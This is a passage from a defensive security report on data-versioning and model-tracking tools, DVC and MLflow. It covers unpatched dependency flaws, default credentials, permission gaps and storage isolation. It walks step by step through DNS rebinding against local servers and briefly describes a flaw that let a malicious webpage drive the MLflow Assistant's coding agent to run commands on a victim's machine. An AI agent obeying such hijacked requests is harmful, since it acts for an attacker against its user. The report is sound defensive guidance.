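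The flaw still had no fix in autumn 2026. On October 31, Debian's *diskcache* page listed it as open, and Debian was still packaging 5.6.3, the last version known to be vulnerable. Updating DVC doesn't solve the problem either. Version 3.67.0 came out a month after the disclosure, but its list of changes doesn't mention DiskCache (Kuprieiev, skshetry and colleagues, 2026, *DVC*). NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_evaluator.adapters.caching.diskcaching* shows that the company removed pickle from its own copy of the library and stores plain bytes and JSON text instead. DVC users can set "core.site_cache_dir" to a folder that only they can write to. They lose little, since DVC can rebuild the databases.

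Some teams keep one copy of their datasets in a shared cache on a server, and everyone's projects link to it. Anyone with write access to that folder may be able to change the data in all those projects, and the "verify" setting won't detect the change because it checks only downloads.

### Advisories for DVC and for a product with the same name

DepScope lists no advisories for DVC or dvc-data. It counts only flaws in a package's own code, so it doesn't flag dvc-data for requiring the vulnerable DiskCache. To find such flaws, a team needs a scanner that also checks dependencies.

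CVE-2024-11311 to CVE-2024-11315 concern a TRCore product that is also called DVC but is unrelated to Data Version Control. A search by name alone will return them, so a team should check the vendor before acting on a report.

### Reviews, signatures and write-once storage

The simplest defence against a changed remote is to turn on "verify" in the committed configuration file, so that everyone who clones the project gets the setting. The data is then only as trustworthy as the pointer files in Git. Most Git hosting services can require approval from chosen people before anyone changes a particular file. The hospital group could require this for its pointer files, dvc.lock, dvc.yaml and the DVC configuration file.

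A reviewer learns almost nothing from seeing one hash replace another. For a folder, they can download the old and new indexes and compare them. If a colleague says they added 50 scans, but the hashes of 300 existing scans have also changed, the reviewer will see this without opening an image. A single large file, such as a model, has no index, so the reviewer has to test the new version.

Signed commits show whose cryptographic key approved a change. If the Git host rejects unsigned commits, a thief with only a stolen password can't change a pointer file, unless the password also lets them register a new key. The signature covers the hash in the pointer file, not the data, so it protects the data only if DVC recomputes the hash. Signing doesn't stop a dishonest colleague with a valid key.

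Write-once storage prevents the swap in the bucket. It suits DVC's hash-based addresses because normal work never requires overwriting a file. Google Cloud and Azure offer retention rules that block overwriting and deletion for a set period. These rules can also stop the contractor's collision attack, provided the group tests the copy already in the bucket, not one the contractor sent by email.

Amazon's Object Lock preserves the old version of a file, but a user with write access can still upload a new version to the same address, and an ordinary download returns the new one. The plan from DVC's forum to keep old versions and deny deletion has the same weakness. Both let the team recover the original after an attack, but users can download the replacement in the meantime. Amazon also lets a bucket's owner require every upload to include a condition that it succeed only if the address is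 empty. This works only if the uploading program sends that condition, so a team should test it with DVC first.

Under strict write-once rules, a damaged upload like tfriedel's would block its address until the retention period ended, and the hospital could not promptly delete the scans of a patient who withdrew consent.

If files in the bucket can still be overwritten, the team can watch for a second version at the same address, which is worth checking even though it may only be a repair. A scheduled job can also recompute the MD5 hash of each file in the bucket and compare it with the file's address. The job does not need access to Git, but it has to read all the data, which can be expensive for a large remote. It may also raise false alarms for text files stored by DVC versions before 3.0, which ignored differences between Windows and Unix line endings when computing the hash.

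## MLflow servers with no login or a default password

Unlike DVC, MLflow has its own login, but it is off by default. According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, an operator has to install an extra component, set a secret key and start the server with a particular option to turn it on. If someone later restarts the server without that option, for example by using an outdated start-up script, the login is off again. In 2025, MLflow's documentation still marked the feature as experimental.

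### What an anonymous visitor can do

Suppose the hospital research group starts using MLflow and opens a tracking server to the hospital's network so that everyone can compare results. Nobody turns on the login. Anyone who can connect to the server now has the same rights as the people who train the models:

| Action | What it covers |
|---|---|
| List | Experiments, runs with their settings and results, registered models, names of artifacts |
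| Download | Model files with their weights, and any training data that the group logged as artifacts |
| Change | Add a model version, rename a model, move an alias, edit a run's results |
| Delete | Runs, experiments, models and model versions |

A visitor can download files this easily when the server proxies access to the bucket. With direct access, the visitor would still need a credential for the bucket. Signed links would not protect the group, because a server with no login will sign a link for anyone.

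A visitor can do harm without uploading a file, for example by moving the alias "champion" back to an outdated version of a model. Tenable's *MLflow Unauthenticated Access* (2024), a rule for the company's security scanner, rates the missing login as critical because a visitor can alter experiments and models. Recent MLflow versions also include a gateway that sends prompts to commercial language models and keeps the team's API keys on the server. A visitor who can query the gateway can run up the team's bill without seeing a key.

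The group would also have trouble working out afterwards who did what, because without a login the server has no verified user name to record. At best, a log shows the network address a request came from.

### How many servers are exposed

There seems to be no sound count of exposed MLflow servers. The closest figure comes from the security company Protect AI. Its *AIØD*, an early post about a flaw that MLflow has since patched, reported that a scan had found more than 800 publicly accessible organizations using MLflow. The figure is for organizations, not servers, and does not separate those with a login from those without.

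Newer scans by Censys, an internet-scanning company, found AI software at 267,915 addresses in July 2026, up from 164,088 nine months earlier, according to Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). The count covers 44 products, and the automation tool n8n accounts for more than two fifths of it. The article gives no number for MLflow.

MLflow's share is probably small. CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)*, a report on attacks in summer 2026, says the attacks were limited in scale because few MLflow servers are exposed, but it doesn't give a number either. None of these scans can detect a server like the hospital's, which is open only to people on an internal network.

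### The default password

Until September 2026, the first time MLflow started with the login enabled, it created an administrator account with a default name and password. These came from a configuration file that was the same in every copy of the software. The documentation printed both and recommended changing the password "as soon as possible". On a server where nobody had changed it, anyone who had read the documentation could log in as the administrator, who can read, replace and delete everything on the server and create more administrators.

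Peter Girnus of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, a program that collects reports of software flaws and passes them to the makers, reported the default password to MLflow's developers on October 14, 2025. Eleven days earlier, the program had published *MLflow Weak Password Requirements Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), about passwords that were too easy to guess. It published the report on the default password, *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), on February 19, 2026, and the CVE record, CVE-2026-2635, followed a day later.

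MLflow's source code still contained a default password in April. In *The Password Was "password1234". It Was Shipped That Way on Purpose*, Gopinath (2026) describes finding it and reporting it along with eight other problems. The maintainers replied, "We don't consider this a remote vulnerability." In their view, the fault lay with an operator who turned on the login but ignored the instruction to change the password. They agreed that the server should at least give a warning, and added one at start-up in version 3.12.0.

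MLflow's developers removed the default password in version 3.16.1, released on September 17, 2026. Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* (2026), a reprint of the project's notes, lists the removal as a breaking change, presumably because installation scripts that relied on the old password would stop working. The Zero Day Initiative updated its advisory on October 20 and now names 3.16.1 as the fixed version.

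In the meantime, vulnerability databases disagreed about which versions were safe:

| Source | Affected or fixed versions |
|---|---|
| Snyk's *Use of Default Credentials Affecting mlflow package, versions [2.3.2,]* (2026) | Every version from 2.3.2 on is affected |
| Tenable's *MLflow < 3.8.0 Authentication Bypass (ZDI-26-111)* | Fixed in 3.8.0 |
| OSV's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) | Only 3.4.0 is listed as affected |
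| Zero Day Initiative, since October 2026 | Fixed in 3.16.1 |

Version 3.8.0 can't have removed the default password, because Gopinath found it months later. Tenable's rule checks only the version number that the server reports and doesn't try to log in. It would therefore have passed a server running 3.9.0 with the default password and flagged one running 3.7.0 whose operator had changed it. For this flaw, the version number matters much less than whether anyone has changed the password.

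Since the fix, a new MLflow installation no longer comes with a publicly known default password, so the operator has to supply one. Upgrading an older installation probably doesn't change its password, because MLflow keeps accounts in a database and uses the password in the configuration file only if the administrator account doesn't exist yet. The operator of an older server should change the password by hand. They should also check for administrator accounts that nobody on the team created, because any that an intruder added would still work after the password change.

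Replacing the default password with a weak one wouldn't help much. According to its documentation, MLflow doesn't limit login attempts, so an attacker can keep guessing. Before version 3.17.0, MLflow also seems not to have applied its password rules when a user changed an existing password.

### Two severity scores for one password

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) records that the flaw had a severity score of 9.8 in February 2026. OSV's entry, last changed on October 21, gives 7.3. Both scores describe an attack over a network that needs no account and no help from a victim. They differ only in the level of harm to the data's secrecy, integrity and availability, which is serious for all three in the higher score and limited in the lower one.

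Neither record includes a reason for the change. The Zero Day Initiative issued the CVE and updated its own advisory the day before, so it probably lowered the score. The lower rating is hard to reconcile with the flaw's description, which still includes running code as the administrator. An administrator can also copy or delete every model, which is about the most damage anyone can do to an MLflow server.

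The maintainers had objected to a different part of the score, arguing that it should not assume an attacker without privileges because only the administrator who sets up the server can create the weakness. Gopinath answered that this confuses what the operator must do with what the attacker needs. Gopinath is right about the definition, and the later score also assumes that the attacker needs no privileges. But the maintainers' point matters for risk, because a server is in danger only if its operator turned on the login, kept the default password and let strangers connect. Nobody knows how many did all three. EPSS, a statistical estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, was only 1.1% in April.

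A team may see either score, depending on which database its scanner uses. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-421* (2026), an entry from a separate database for Python packages, still listed 9.8 in July. NVD's *CVE-2026-2635 Detail* (2026), the US government's entry, has no score of its own.

### How a website could reach a server on a laptop

Websites may be able to reach an MLflow server that accepts connections only from the laptop it runs on, because the laptop's web browser runs scripts from every site the user visits. A data scientist who uses MLflow only on their own laptop may overlook this risk and see no need for a password.

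Under the same-origin policy, browsers let a script freely read responses only from servers with the same protocol, host name and port number as the script's own page. A script on a page from news.example cannot normally read responses from a server at "localhost", the laptop's name for itself. The weakness is that the browser compares host names, while connections go to numeric addresses. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into addresses, and whoever owns a name decides which address it leads to.

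DNS rebinding exploits this by changing the address behind a name after the page has loaded:

1. The data scientist opens a page at news.example, a site that the attacker controls. DNS gives the address of the attacker's server, and the browser loads the page and its script from there.
2. The attacker changes the DNS entry, so that news.example now leads to 127.0.0.1, the address that every computer uses for itself.
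3. The script asks for more data from news.example. The browser looks up the name again and connects to the laptop's own MLflow server.
4. The name and port have not changed, so the browser lets the script read the response. The script then sends it to the attacker.

The attacker has to serve the page on the same port number that MLflow uses, which is easy because most people keep the default. The data scientist doesn't have to click anything on the page.

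MLflow was open to this attack up to version 3.4.0. GitLab's *CVE-2025-14279* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.1 and notes that a malicious website could read, change and delete experiments. The entry mentions only experiments, but the script might also have been able to download models, since a server without a login doesn't restrict that either. The attack also works against a shared server inside a company if the attacker can guess its internal address. The firewall doesn't stop it, because the request comes from an employee's browser. The server's log would show an ordinary visit from that employee's machine, unless it also recorded the host name.

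### The host-name check

A server can detect the attack from the host name in the request. Browsers copy this name from the web address into the Host header of every request, and a script cannot change it. The request in step 3 therefore reaches MLflow with the name news.example, which is not the name of any MLflow server.

Since version 3.5.0, MLflow has compared this field with a list of permitted names and refused the request if the name is missing from it. MLflow's *Protect Your Tracking Server from Network Exposure* describes this setting together with two related ones:

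| Setting | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed hosts | The names under which the server accepts requests | "localhost" and private network addresses |
| Cross-origin (CORS) origins | Which other websites' scripts may call the server from a browser | Pages that come from the user's own machine |
| Frame options | Which websites may show MLflow inside their own pages | Only MLflow's own site |

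The cross-origin setting deals with a simpler attack, in which a script on another site openly calls the MLflow server. Browsers usually stop the script from reading the response, but some requests still reach the server and could change or delete data on it.

The defaults suit a laptop, but when a team gives its server a name such as mlflow.hospital.example, an administrator has to add that name to the list, or the server will reject colleagues' requests. Allowing every name with an asterisk is quicker, but it makes the check useless, and MLflow's documentation advises against it. An administrator can also accidentally disable all three protections by starting the server with options for gunicorn or waitress, two alternative programs for running Python web services.

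MLflow corrected the check in November 2026. In version 3.18.0, patterns that look like IP addresses match only real IP addresses. Before that, a pattern such as 192.168.*, an example from MLflow's documentation, could apparently also match a domain name that began with the same digits, which an attacker can create.

### Relying on the network for protection

Many teams leave the login off deliberately because only colleagues can reach the server. A login also has drawbacks, since every script and automated build needs a password, and MLflow can store passwords in an unencrypted file on each user's disk. *InferD* (2026), a paper about decoy servers for studying attackers, observes that programs for running AI models also often rely on a trusted network, which the operator must provide. One of its examples is Ray, a system for spreading computations over many machines, whose dashboard has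 no login by design because its developers expect a firewall around it.

Many operators don't provide the firewall. *InferD* cites a study of 320,102 language-model services that anyone on the internet could reach, many of which lacked authentication. Those operators may have made mistakes that a careful team could avoid.

DNS rebinding is a stronger objection, because it works even when the firewall is set up correctly. A similar flaw appeared later in MLflow 3.9.0, which introduced the MLflow Assistant. The Assistant can pass tasks to the coding agent Claude Code and was supposed to accept requests only from the user's own machine. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-2611* (2026), it didn't properly check which website a request came from. A malicious page could call the Assistant through the victim's browser, give it full access and have it run commands on the victim's machine. MLflow's developers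 fixed this in 3.10.0. In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported attacks that used another interface without a login to make MLflow servers send requests into their own internal networks.

The default password is a reason to restrict network access even when a server has a login. The login was worthless there, and a closed network would have kept strangers out. A closed network would also have helped with the flaw in CrowdSec's report, which left part of the server open even with the login turned on. But a team that relies only on the network is still exposed to attacks through its own browsers.

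Running MLflow without a login is reasonable for one person using a current version with the default settings on a laptop. It is riskier on the hospital's server, because hundreds of people and machines may be on the same network, and any of them could copy or replace a model. MLflow's developers and CrowdSec both recommend a private network connection or a reverse proxy. A proxy that requires credentials gives the group a login that doesn't depend on MLflow's code, as long as the firewall blocks every other route to the server. MLflow's own login is still worth turning on behind the proxy, because the proxy controls only who can reach the server. With that login on, MLflow by default lets every logged-in user read everything but requires further permission to change or delete a colleague's model.

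## MLflow's permissions and the storage bucket beneath them

Once MLflow requires users to log in, it can give each of them different rights. Suppose the hospital's imaging group shares its tracking server with the billing team. The imaging group trained a confidential model in experiment 42 and registered it as tumour-finder. Only the imaging group should be able to download the model's weights.

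Even with MLflow's login turned on, every logged-in user has READ permission by default on every experiment and model on the server, which is enough to download the weights. To keep out a team such as billing, the operator has to change the `default_permission` setting, exclude the team explicitly, or divide the server into workspaces. All three methods apply only to requests that go through the tracking server, so someone with their own credential for the storage bucket can still copy the model.

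### Permission levels and roles

An administrator can grant five levels, which MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* defines:

| Level | What it allows |
|---|---|
| READ | Viewing and downloading |
| USE | The same, plus using something without changing it, such as sending a prompt through the gateway |
| EDIT | The same, plus making changes |
| MANAGE | The same, plus deleting and giving other people access |
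| DENY | Nothing, whatever the user's other grants for the same resource |

According to MLflow's list of requests, a user with EDIT permission on a registered model can add a version or move an alias, and so decide which model a hospital program loads next. Whoever creates an experiment or registered model automatically gets MANAGE permission on it and can share it without asking an administrator.

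Since version 3.13, administrators have been able to bundle permissions into roles. In MLflow, a role is a list of grants, each with a type of resource, a name or number, and a level. A role for people who may read the confidential model needs two grants:

```
experiment         42              READ
registered_model   tumour-finder   READ
```

An asterisk in place of the number covers every experiment, including future ones. The administrator can assign a new colleague the role instead of repeating each grant. An administrator or the resource's owner can also grant a permission directly to one user.

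MLflow added the DENY permission in version 3.17.0, which Releasebot dates to October 7, 2026. It allows exceptions to broader permissions, so a user with EDIT on all experiments and DENY on experiment 42 can edit every experiment except that one.

### The default permission

A narrower grant cannot reduce a user's access below the default permission. An MLflow post introducing roles gives the example of an external helper with "READ on experiment 42 only". On a server with the default settings and no workspaces, this helper could also read every other experiment, and the grant would add nothing.

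The default has worked this way since version 3.13. In earlier versions, a grant on one resource could override it, and NewReleases' *github mlflow/mlflow v3.13.0* lists the change as a breaking one. DENY was not added until 3.17, so on the versions in between, a team that kept the default and did not use workspaces could not hide an individual experiment from an ordinary user. A team that had excluded somebody from an experiment before upgrading should test whether the exclusion still works.

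The operator can set default_permission to NO_PERMISSIONS, so that users can access only what someone has granted them. This closes tumour-finder to the billing team, but it also closes every other experiment, and people often share a server to compare results. An administrator could restore some of that sharing by giving each team READ on all experiments, but on an undivided server this would include the other team's. The administrator or the owners would have to grant access to each new experiment separately.

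NO_PERMISSIONS also lets the model's owners decide who gets access. Anyone with MANAGE on experiment 42 can give a billing analyst access with one direct grant. If the billing team's role contains a DENY for the experiment, that grant has no effect, and only an administrator can change the role. The hospital could combine NO_PERMISSIONS with a DENY for people who must never see the model.

### Workspaces

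Workspaces, which are off by default, divide one server into separate areas, each with its own experiments, models and roles. An asterisk in a role covers only the workspace the role belongs to. If the hospital creates one workspace for imaging and one for billing, the administrator can let the imaging group read all of its own experiments without opening any to the billing team.

Two grants apply to a whole workspace. USE makes someone a member, who can enter the workspace and create experiments and models there. MANAGE makes someone a workspace manager, with full control over its contents and over other people's roles in it. A non-member can still get access to a single experiment through a direct grant, as an example in MLflow's *Workspace Permissions* shows.

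MLflow's documentation is inconsistent about what an ordinary workspace member can read. *Workspace Permissions* says members can read everything in the workspace. One table in MLflow's role guide agrees, but the guide says elsewhere that membership alone gives no access to individual resources. An administrator can remove the uncertainty for most users by explicitly granting READ to those who should have it. To check what everyone else can see, the administrator can call an MLflow function that returns a user's effective permission on a resource, using the same rules MLflow applies to real requests.

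According to the role guide, turning on the grant_default_workspace_access setting extends the default permission to named workspaces, so the billing team might again have READ on the imaging group's models. A hospital that uses workspaces to keep teams apart should leave it off.

When you turn on workspaces, MLflow assigns all existing experiments and models to a workspace called "default", according to MLflow's *Workspaces*. If tumour-finder was already on the server, it would start there, and the group would have to protect it in "default" or recreate it in the imaging workspace.

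### Permissions for runs, logged models and versions

Before MLflow 3.17, a user who could read an experiment could also read everything in it. Administrators can now set separate permissions for an experiment's contents, including its runs and logged models. A logged model is MLflow 3's record of a trained model. It has its own ID and exists whether or not anyone registers the model. Administrators can also set a separate permission for model versions within a registered model.

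For example, someone who labels results could have READ on experiments and EDIT on runs, which would let them correct a run's details but not rename or delete the experiment.

These new grants cover all resources of one type. The server rejects any attempt to grant or deny access to a single run or logged model because, according to the role guide, such a grant might work when a user opened a run directly but fail in a search. Denying the billing team access to all logged models would therefore protect tumour-finder but also lock the team out of its own models. To hide one model, the administrator has to block access to the experiment it belongs to.

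Grants of this kind can also cover more than an administrator expects. If the hospital gives someone only EDIT on runs, that person can edit the runs in every experiment they can read, which by default is every experiment on the server. If the default were NO_PERMISSIONS, the grant would have no effect until somebody also gave them READ on an experiment.

### How the server resolves a request

The role guide sets out the order in which the server applies these rules:

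1. The server allows any request from a platform administrator, a user with unrestricted rights on the whole server.
2. It treats a workspace manager as having MANAGE on everything in that workspace. A DENY doesn't restrict a manager.
3. If the request concerns a run, logged model or model version, the user must have at least READ on the experiment or registered model that contains it.
4. The server combines the user's grants from all their roles in the workspace. The highest level wins, but a DENY beats them all.
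5. For a run, logged model or model version, a grant on that type of resource decides. If the user has none, their permission on the experiment or registered model decides.
6. If the result is below the default permission, the server raises it to the default. It doesn't raise a DENY, or a refusal because the user does not belong to the workspace.

For example, a billing analyst with no grants might request the logged model from experiment 42. The analyst is neither an administrator nor a manager, but passes the third step because the default gives them READ on the experiment. Since they have no grant on logged models, the server uses their experiment permission and lets them download the weights. If one of the analyst's roles contained a DENY for experiment 42, the request would fail at the third step, even if another role gave them MANAGE on all logged models.

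A default permission above READ can cancel restrictions without warning. For example, a user with EDIT on an experiment but only READ on runs normally can't change its runs. But if the operator has set the default to EDIT, the last step raises that user's permission on runs to EDIT.

### Who can download tumour-finder

The table compares four ways to set up the hospital's server. The imaging colleague has the role that grants READ on experiment 42 and the registered model. The new user has an account but no role yet.

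| Setup | Imaging colleague | Billing analyst | New user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings (READ for everyone) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Default changed to NO_PERMISSIONS | Yes | No | No |
| Default settings, with DENY for experiment 42 and tumour-finder in the billing team's role | Yes | No | Yes |
| Workspaces on, with the model in the imaging workspace and no default access across workspaces | Yes | No | No |

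Platform administrators can download the model in all four cases.

DENY on its own protects the model only from people who have the role that contains it. If an administrator creates an account for a visiting student and forgets to assign the role, the student can download the weights. DENY can also block someone who should have access. A person who works for both teams has both roles, and the DENY in one cancels the READ in the other.

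If the imaging group retrains tumour-finder in experiment 58, the DENY rule for experiment 42 doesn't cover the retrained model, so experiment 58 needs its own rule. In version 3.17, someone with EDIT could also rename a registered model, and a DENY for the old name would apparently no longer apply, because MLflow ties a grant on a registered model to its name. Since version 3.18.0, from November 2026, the server has blocked renaming a model while a role refers to it by name.

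For the hospital, workspaces are the best of the four because a new experiment or account starts closed off from the other team, while colleagues can still share freely within their own team. NO_PERMISSIONS suits a small server where people rarely need each other's results. DENY works best when added to workspaces or NO_PERMISSIONS.

### Three routes to the same weights

A user can ask MLflow for the same model in three ways, and the permission that matters is not the same for all of them:

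| Route | How the user identifies the model | What they need READ on |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact of a run | By the run's ID | The experiment |
| Logged model | By the model's own ID | The experiment |
| Model version | By name and version number, or by alias | The registered model |

Separate grants on runs, logged models or versions can narrow access further, but a user who can't read the experiment or registered model can't reach its contents.

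The first two routes overlap because of a change in MLflow 3. Version 2 kept a model's files among the artifacts of the run that produced it, while version 3 keeps them in a separate models folder within the experiment, according to Databricks. Users can still load a version 3 model by its run's ID, although MLflow's developers plan to remove this option. A run's artifacts may also still include models from version 2 and any extra copies that a training script saved there. Denying access to the experiment covers both routes, but denying access to logged models alone could leave these copies accessible.

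It does not close the third, because a DENY on an experiment has no effect on a registered model, which is a separate resource with its own permission. If the administrator denies access to experiment 42 but forgets the registry, the billing analyst still has READ on tumour-finder by default. The server checks only this permission before it returns the location of a version's files. It also has a route that serves the files themselves, mentioned in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-69148* (2026).

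A model can also be exposed through a second registered name. A user can register a new version from a run, a logged model or an existing version, according to MathWorks' *MLflow MATLAB Fluent API*. Suppose an imaging colleague registers the model again as tumour-finder-test. The DENY for tumour-finder doesn't apply to the new name, so under the default settings everyone on the server can download the same weights. The colleague has not broken any rule and may not notice the exposure.

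To close all three routes with DENY, the hospital therefore has to apply it to the experiment and to every registered model that contains a version of tumour-finder. With NO_PERMISSIONS or workspaces, the billing team would have no access to a second name from the start. Either way, the rules help only if the server applies them on every route, which it has not always done. OSV's *CVE-2026-33866* (2026) records a download route that did not check the experiment's permission.

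### Credentials that bypass MLflow

A billing analyst who has a cloud credential for the artifact bucket can download tumour-finder despite a DENY in MLflow. The hospital may have given all its analysts a cloud role that can read every bucket in the account, or it may have left old credentials in place for experiments that still depend on direct access. An administrator who wants to know who can download tumour-finder therefore has to check the bucket's rules as well as MLflow's roles.

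Teams that need direct access can use the cloud provider's rules to keep their files apart. With workspaces on, MLflow puts each workspace's files under a separate prefix, the first part of a file's address in the bucket:

```
BUCKET hospital-mlflow
  workspaces/imaging/42/...
  workspaces/billing/57/...
```

The hospital could limit the billing team's cloud role to addresses that begin with workspaces/billing. The developer of a separate MLflow workspace plugin, zeroae, recommends the same method. It works better here than in a DVC remote, where hash-based addresses mix all datasets together. When workspaces are on, MLflow rejects requests to store an experiment's files elsewhere, so users can't bypass this layout. Files from before the change may still have addresses without a prefix, so the bucket's rules need to cover those separately.

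### The server as the only holder of credentials

With proxied access, the hospital can remove all bucket credentials except those of the server and a few cloud administrators. This is the safer choice for tumour-finder, but it makes the server a much more valuable target.

An intruder who can run programs on the MLflow server can use the server's cloud role to copy or overwrite every model in the bucket, regardless of MLflow's permissions. By default, the server keeps its users and permissions in basic_auth.db, a file in the folder from which the operator started it. Someone who can change that file could probably make themselves an administrator, so it needs as much protection as the cloud credentials.

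A mistake in the server's permission check can expose files even without an intruder. For a proxied download, the server uses the file's path to determine which experiment's permission applies. The notes for version 3.18.0 on Releasebot list fixes to this step for paths with unusual capitalization or extra dots.

Some large installations run a second MLflow server that handles only artifacts, to reduce the load on the first. Unless the operator turns on the login for the artifact server too, anyone who can connect to it may be able to download files without a password.

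The server checks the user's permission before it signs a link, but removing that permission afterwards doesn't cancel the link, which works until it expires. Users' machines must also be able to connect to the bucket to use signed links. If all files pass through the server instead, the hospital can set the bucket to accept connections only from the server's network, which would make a stolen server credential useless elsewhere. MLflow 3.18.0 added a mode in which the server provides only signed links to run and model files and doesn't pass on the files itself. MLflow describes this mode as reducing the server's workload, but a hospital that chose it would have to give up the network restriction.

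### Separate buckets, credentials and servers

An administrator can give a workspace its own bucket, as MLflow's *Getting Started with Workspaces* explains. This simplifies the bucket's rules and makes it harder to accidentally grant access to the wrong files. A separate bucket doesn't protect the imaging group from an intruder on the server if the same server role can open both buckets.

Separate credentials for each workspace add further protection. MLflow's *Workspace Providers* describes how an operator can write code to select a bucket and credential for a sensitive team. A request in the billing workspace would then run with a credential that can't open the imaging bucket, so the storage provider would refuse the download even if MLflow missed a permission check. The server can still obtain both credentials, and so can anyone who controls it.

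Only separate servers limit what such an intruder can reach. The imaging server and the billing server would each have a role that covers only its own bucket.

| Arrangement | A stolen billing user's cloud credential, under direct access | A missed check in MLflow | An intruder in control of the server billing uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared bucket and one server role | Both teams' files | Both teams' files | Both teams' files |
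| Separate prefixes or buckets, one server role | Billing's files | Both teams' files | Both teams' files |
| Separate buckets, with a credential for each workspace | Billing's files | Billing's files, if the request stays in that workspace | Both teams' files |
| Separate servers, roles and buckets | Billing's files | Billing's files | Billing's files |

The first column assumes that the hospital limits each team's cloud credentials to its own files wherever the layout allows it.

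MLflow's documentation says workspaces are "not a hard isolation boundary" and recommends independent installations for strict separation. The hospital would then have to update two servers and manage two sets of accounts, and the teams could no longer compare results in one place. That is a lot of extra work for two teams that only want to keep their experiments tidy. It is easier to justify for a model trained on patients' scans, especially since the billing team probably has little reason to use the imaging group's server.

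### OpenShift AI and Unity Catalog

Red Hat OpenShift AI, a commercial platform for building and running models, authorizes each MLflow request through Kubernetes, the system that manages programs across the platform's machines. Red Hat's *About MLflow* describes a single MLflow server shared by all projects, with one workspace for each project. Each request includes a token that identifies the user to Kubernetes. The MLflow server passes this token to Kubernetes, which checks whether the user may perform the requested action in that project.

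People who already have the right to view, edit or administer a project get the corresponding rights in MLflow. If the hospital removes a departing engineer from the project in Kubernetes, the engineer loses access to its models in MLflow at the same time. The drawback is that a technician who needs to view a project to see whether its programs are running can also read its models. Kubernetes also has no DENY rule, so the simplest way to hide tumour-finder from some members of a project is to put it in another project.

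This design replaces MLflow's list of permissions but keeps the MLflow server. If the server's code doesn't check a request with Kubernetes, Kubernetes can't block it. The bucket also still needs its own access rules, because anyone who reads it directly bypasses MLflow.

Databricks' hosted version of MLflow works with Unity Catalog, the company's central catalogue of data and models. In the workflow Databricks describes, a newly trained model belongs to an experiment, and the user then registers it in Unity Catalog. An administrator presumably has to check permissions in both places, as with the open-source server.

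Databricks and open-source MLflow differ more in how they handle storage. MLflow's Java reference includes Databricks-specific requests that return credentials for reading or writing one logged model's files. If those credentials work only for that model, the storage provider can refuse requests for any other, and a stolen credential exposes only that model. With open-source proxied access, every request reaches the bucket under a role that can open every model. The service that issues Databricks' credentials also needs access to every model, but Databricks, rather than the hospital, has to protect it.

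## MLflow requests that skipped the permission check

MLflow's permissions protect a model only if the server checks them before answering a request. Four flaws published in 2026 caused it to skip this check for some requests, even with login turned on. Two let any logged-in user download or list models that an administrator had blocked them from accessing. The other two let people without an account start jobs on the server and read the results.

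### How the server finds a check

Each kind of request to MLflow has its own web address. There is one for reading an experiment, another for deleting it, and so on. With the login on, the server normally checks the user's password first. It then looks for the address in a list that pairs addresses with permission checks, and runs the check it finds. Part of the list on the hospital's server might have looked like this:

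```
REQUEST                           CHECK
Read experiment 42                Does the user have READ on it?
Delete experiment 42              Does the user have MANAGE on it?
Download a saved model's files    (no entry)
```

If the list had no entry for an address, the server skipped the permission check and carried out the request. A developer who added a feature therefore also had to add a check in another part of the code. Forgetting the check caused no error, because the feature still worked for everyone who was supposed to use it.

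MLflow's developers left out permission checks several times. NVD's *CVE-2025-15381 Detail* describes missing checks for traces, which are records of the steps an AI application took. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-3198* describes three more missing checks in the gateway, which let any logged-in user list the gateway's secrets and model definitions. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-2651*, another missing check let users write to other people's artifacts until version 3.10.0.

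### Downloading another team's model

CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency response team, published CVE-2026-33866 on April 7. Sławomir Zakrzewski of the security company AFINE had found that MLflow did not check permissions at an address its web pages use to download saved models. A user with no permission on an experiment could download its model files by sending a request directly to that address.

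If the hospital had set the default permission to NO_PERMISSIONS, the billing analyst couldn't have opened experiment 42 but could still have downloaded tumour-finder, including its weights, through this address. The analyst would probably have needed the model's ID, which is too long to guess.

The flaw mattered only to teams that had restricted reading in this way, since the default setting already gave the analyst access.

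Under proxied access, the request would have got past the bucket's own rules, but a separate server, role and bucket for the imaging group would have stopped it.

All versions up to 3.10.1 have the flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-94* (2026) lists the first test release of 3.11.0 as the fixed version.

CERT Polska's advisory also covers CVE-2026-33865, which let a logged-in user upload a malicious model description file that ran code in a colleague's browser when the colleague viewed it. The code could act with the colleague's rights, so its requests would have passed even a correct permission check.

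### Listing every model version

A search is harder to protect than a download because it doesn't name one specific model. The server has to run the search and then remove the results that the user isn't allowed to see. MLflow has a separate list of the filters that do this. It needs another list for GraphQL, a query language that lets users request many kinds of data through one address, because the server has to check each requested field.

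The request to search model versions was missing from all of these lists, according to Corgea's *MLflow authenticated users can enumerate any registered model versions*. Any logged-in user could therefore see the names, descriptions, tags and storage locations of all model versions on the server, whatever their permissions. This flaw, CVE-2026-2734, affected MLflow versions up to 3.9.0, and the developers fixed it in 3.10.0.

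The billing analyst could have learned that tumour-finder existed and where its files were, but the search did not return the weights. An analyst who also had a cloud credential for the bucket would have known which files to copy. A version's storage location can also include the model's ID, so on a server running 3.9.0, the analyst could probably have found the ID with this search and then exploited CVE-2026-33866 to download the model.

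Version 3.10.0 left open another way to get some of this information. The notes for 3.17.0 on Releasebot list a fix for GraphQL queries that requested a run and, through it, the model versions made from it. Until October 2026, the server apparently didn't check the user's permission on the registered model for these queries.

### Why the download flaw scored only 4.3

OSV gives a severity score of 4.3 to the flaw that allowed model files to be downloaded. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2660* (2026) gives a higher score, 6.5, to the flaw that only allowed them to be listed.

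Both scores describe an easy attack over a network by someone with an ordinary account. Neither flaw lets the attacker change or delete anything, so both get zero for harm to integrity and availability. The only difference is the rating for confidentiality:

| Part of the score | CVE-2026-33866 (download) | CVE-2026-2734 (list) |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of attack | 2.835 | 2.835 |
| Harm to confidentiality | 1.412 ("low") | 3.595 ("high") |
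| Harm to integrity and availability | 0 | 0 |
| Total, rounded up to one decimal | 4.3 | 6.5 |

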